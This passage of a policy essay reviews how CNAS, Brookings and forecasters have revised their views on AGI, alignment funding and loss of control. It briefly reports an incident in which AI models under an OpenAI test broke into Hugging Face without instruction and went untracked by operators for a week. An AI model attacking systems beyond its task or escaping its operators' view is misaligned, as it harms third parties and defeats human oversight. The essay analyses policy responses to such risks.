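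At CNAS the change is sharper. In 2019 it had promoted a commentary that told readers not to fear a robot uprising. In July 2026 Scanlon and Egan wrote there that the Hugging Face break-in "marks a shift from theory to reality" and that aligning AI with human intentions is an unsolved scientific problem. They asked Washington for four things:

1. more research on alignment, with assurances that companies may cooperate on it without breaking competition law;
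2. official oversight of models that companies use internally, which were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026;
3. compulsory reporting of serious incidents, along the lines of a bill introduced in Congress that June;
4. a larger budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main group of technical experts on advanced AI.

The center receives about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart receives about $88 million. CNAS and two other think tanks have proposed giving the center between $59 million and $100 million. These are small sums by defence standards, and none of the four requests depends on AGI being near. A government could have started on the first request in 2017, when JASON called the verification of AI systems "immature".

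### The institutions' remaining sceptics

CNAS has no single position on AGI. In July 2025 it republished the commentary *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), which praised the White House for leaving the term out of its AI plan. The commentary argued that AGI has no clear definition, that companies gain users and revenue by talking about its arrival, and that policy should focus on using existing AI well, based on evidence. Four months later, CNAS (2025) argued in a report that the government must immediately prepare for risks from rapidly advancing AI, though without heavy regulation. In December, CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) held that uncertainty about AGI "does not absolve policymakers" from taking precautions.

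The lack of an agreed definition of AGI is a good objection to laws that would take effect on the day AGI arrives, since nobody could agree on the day. It does not answer concerns about loss of control, which can happen without AGI. The models that entered Hugging Face were not AGI on any strict definition, and their operators took a week to learn where they had been. Analysts in the 2010s also tied control to AGI when they postponed the question of control because AGI was distant.

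The Brookings commentary shows how quickly a sceptical case can become outdated. It argued in July 2025 that AI firms were not close to building a threatening system, that gains from larger training runs had begun to shrink, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents could soon do research even as well as an ordinary technician. Sixteen months later, OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded on nearly half of its shorter research tasks. The commentary also described AI models as tools that do nothing unless people instruct them. This was literally true in the July case, since OpenAI had set the models a test, but nobody told them to attack another company.

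Other parts of the Brookings argument have held up. The piece noted that the newest gains were confined to fields with checkable answers, which METR's November results broadly support. It accepted that misaligned goals are a real problem and concluded that developers must solve it before they build generally intelligent systems. But it argued that, with limited money and staff, present harms should come first, and it expected work on them to teach lessons for later. The White House committee made nearly the same case in 2016. That case depends on having plenty of time, and the estimate of how much time there was is the part of the Brookings argument that has aged worst.

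Lindsay's reasons depend less on future test scores. He points out that AI companies, defence contractors and procurement offices all gain when officials believe a race for superintelligence is under way, and compares this with earlier exaggeration of cyberwar. He argues that armed forces have automated much of observing and acting, but people still have to decide what matters. He expects military AI to bring familiar problems, such as leaders starting a war because they trust a prediction, or a financial crash when investors lose patience. METR's results on judgment partly support him, although they improved within a year. His worries are compatible with those of Scanlon and Egan, because a government can believe exaggerated claims about AI and also fail to control the AI it has.

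### Who has reviewed an earlier view

Forecasters have been more willing than security analysts to assess their own predictions in public. Cotra did so ten months before her forecast was due. After METR's study of Anthropic, Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 times. Both groups have also criticized the measures they use. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing screenshots of the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work, which goes beyond what the chart measures.

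The security analysts have mostly moved on to new subjects. Horowitz's name is on a volume about AGI seven years after he set AGI aside, but its introduction doesn't revisit his 2018 article or the survey odds he left out. A TIME profile of Scharre traces his work from a book on drones and other autonomous weapons to one on competition with China across all of AI. The analysts may have changed subjects because they changed their minds, or only because clients asked for something different, and an outside reader can't tell which.
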